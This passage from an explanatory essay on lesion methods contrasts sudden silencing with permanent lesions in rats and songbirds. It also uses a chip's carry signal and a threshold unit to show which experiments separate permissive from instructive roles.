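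Fakhar and Hilgetag responded to the chip study by combining lesions, but this would probably reveal less about the chip than it did about their own network. If losing any one of 1,560 transistors stops every game, more than 99% of random sets of ten lesions will also stop every game, unless one lesion compensates for another. With such an all-or-nothing score, all 1,560 transistors would have the same Shapley value. This would correctly show that they are essential, but not which ones belong to an adder and which to a clock.

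Jonas and Kording suggest controlling the task more closely. If the chip repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step, a lesion would be far more informative than a lesion made while a whole game starts up. They point out that neuroscientists can rarely do this with animals, because even simple behaviour involves many kinds of processing at once.

### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

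Silencing a brain area sometimes impairs a task that the area doesn't perform, because it disturbs another area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied learned movements in rats and learned courtship songs in songbirds. Temporarily silencing the rats' motor cortex severely disrupted these movements, and temporarily silencing an area called Nif did the same to the birds' songs. But after permanent lesions of the same areas, both skills recovered spontaneously. If these areas were essential for producing the skills, destroying them should have done at least as much harm as temporarily silencing them.

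In the birds, Otchy and colleagues traced the problem to HVC, a song area that receives signals from Nif. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC. After a permanent lesion, this disturbance disappeared within days, as the song recovered. The timing is consistent with homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own sensitivity to restore their usual level of activity.

The threshold unit from the section on failed predictions shows how such a recovery can work. It needs a total input of 2 to switch on, and half of that is steady background:

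| State | Total input (signal 0, signal 1) | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 2 | 2 | Copies the signal |
| Background just lost | 0, 1 | 2 | Always off |
| Threshold adjusted | 0, 1 | 1 | Copies the signal |
| Background suddenly restored | 1, 2 | 1 | Always on |

The signal always comes from another source, so the area that supplied the background never had the information that the unit copies. Brief silencing ends before the threshold can adjust, so it shows the deficit but not the recovery. The last row shows that restoring the input after the unit has adjusted can itself cause a deficit.

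The important difference here is whether the network has had time to adjust, not whether the experimenter used a drug, light or surgery. In *this week in neuroblunders optogenetics*, a blog post on the study, Neurocritic (2015) quotes the paper's report that some of the first songs after the permanent lesion were also severely degraded. The birds with permanent lesions therefore had a deficit too, but anyone who first tested them a week later could have missed it.

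Neurologists have long known that damage can reduce activity in distant areas that have suddenly lost their input, an effect called diaschisis. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes changes of this kind in monkeys. The researchers silenced the motor cortex with a drug while recording from neurons in the premotor cortex, another movement area, and saw extensive changes on both sides of the brain as soon as the animals' movements became impaired. Experimenters can easily overlook such changes. Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) note that studies that use light to control neurons usually don't record their activity, and those that do often record only at the targeted site.

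Recovery is ambiguous too. Quintana and colleagues note that the lesioned area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over its work. HVC and the song recovered in parallel, which favours the first explanation for Nif. Otchy and colleagues traced the cause only in birds, so this explanation applies to the rats' motor cortex only by analogy.

Recovery also doesn't prove that Nif does nothing for the song in an intact bird, since HVC normally works with Nif's input. Quintana and colleagues distinguish *permissive* from *instructive* roles. A permissive area provides conditions that another area needs to work, while an instructive area provides information that shapes the behaviour. A deficit after temporary silencing doesn't show which role an area has, because losing either kind of input causes a deficit. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links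 to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations gave different results. He thinks any one manipulation may give only partial information because the brain works on several time scales.

If an artificial network's weights and thresholds stay fixed after a lesion, the lesion resembles sudden silencing, however long the experiment lasts. A method that correctly predicts the resulting deficits might therefore predict an animal's behaviour an hour after a lesion but be wrong about the following week.

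### Evidence for a claim about function

On its own, a deficit shows that the unit mattered for that task, in that network, under that lesion. For example, knowing that forcing a particular transistor on stops Donkey Kong from starting would help someone repair the chip, but it isn't enough to determine what the transistor does. That takes further experiments, chosen to distinguish between explanations that fit the first deficit equally well.

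One way to learn more about a unit's function is to change its activity by degrees, in both directions. In the example with faint and loud sounds, halving A's input to C has no effect on either task, while removing it makes faint sounds undetectable. Doubling it raises C's background to 4, and C can no longer tell loud sounds apart. This makes sense if A helps to set the background for both tasks, but would be very strange if A were a detector of faint sounds.

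Restoring part of what the lesion removed can separate permissive from instructive roles. An experimenter could silence Nif and give HVC a steady, unpatterned artificial input. If the bird sang normally, the pattern of the song couldn't be coming from Nif. If the song stayed disrupted, the result would be harder to interpret, because the artificial input might have been too weak or reached the wrong neurons. The experimenter would have to do this before HVC adjusted to the loss, because after that the song would return even without the artificial input.

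Testing several tasks helps show whether a deficit is specific. As the experimenter adds games, the list of transistors that stop Donkey Kong and no other tested game can only get shorter. But the experimenter might learn little about the carry signal even from a hundred games, because each game involves many different operations. A few well-chosen sums would be more useful. With the signal stuck at 1, the chip gets 9 + 8 right and 3 + 4 wrong, so one might guess that the broken part handles small totals. The sum 20 + 3 rules this out, because its total is larger than 17 and the chip still gets it wrong, giving 39 instead of 23.

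The carry explanation predicts that error before anyone tries the sum. The answer should be 16 too high whenever the four lowest binary digits of the two numbers add up to less than 16, and correct otherwise. For example, 20 + 30 should come out as 50, because the lowest four digits are worth 4 and 14, which add up to 18. Few wrong explanations would predict such cases correctly, so each correct prediction is much better evidence about the unit's function than another failed game would be.

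Jonas and Kording describe an even stricter test, which is whether someone understands a part well enough to replace it with an artificial one. For the carry signal, the replacement would have to output 1 when the four lowest digits add up to 16 or more, and 0 otherwise. It would make every sum correct again, and any game that depended on those sums would run correctly, including games that nobody had used in the lesion tests.
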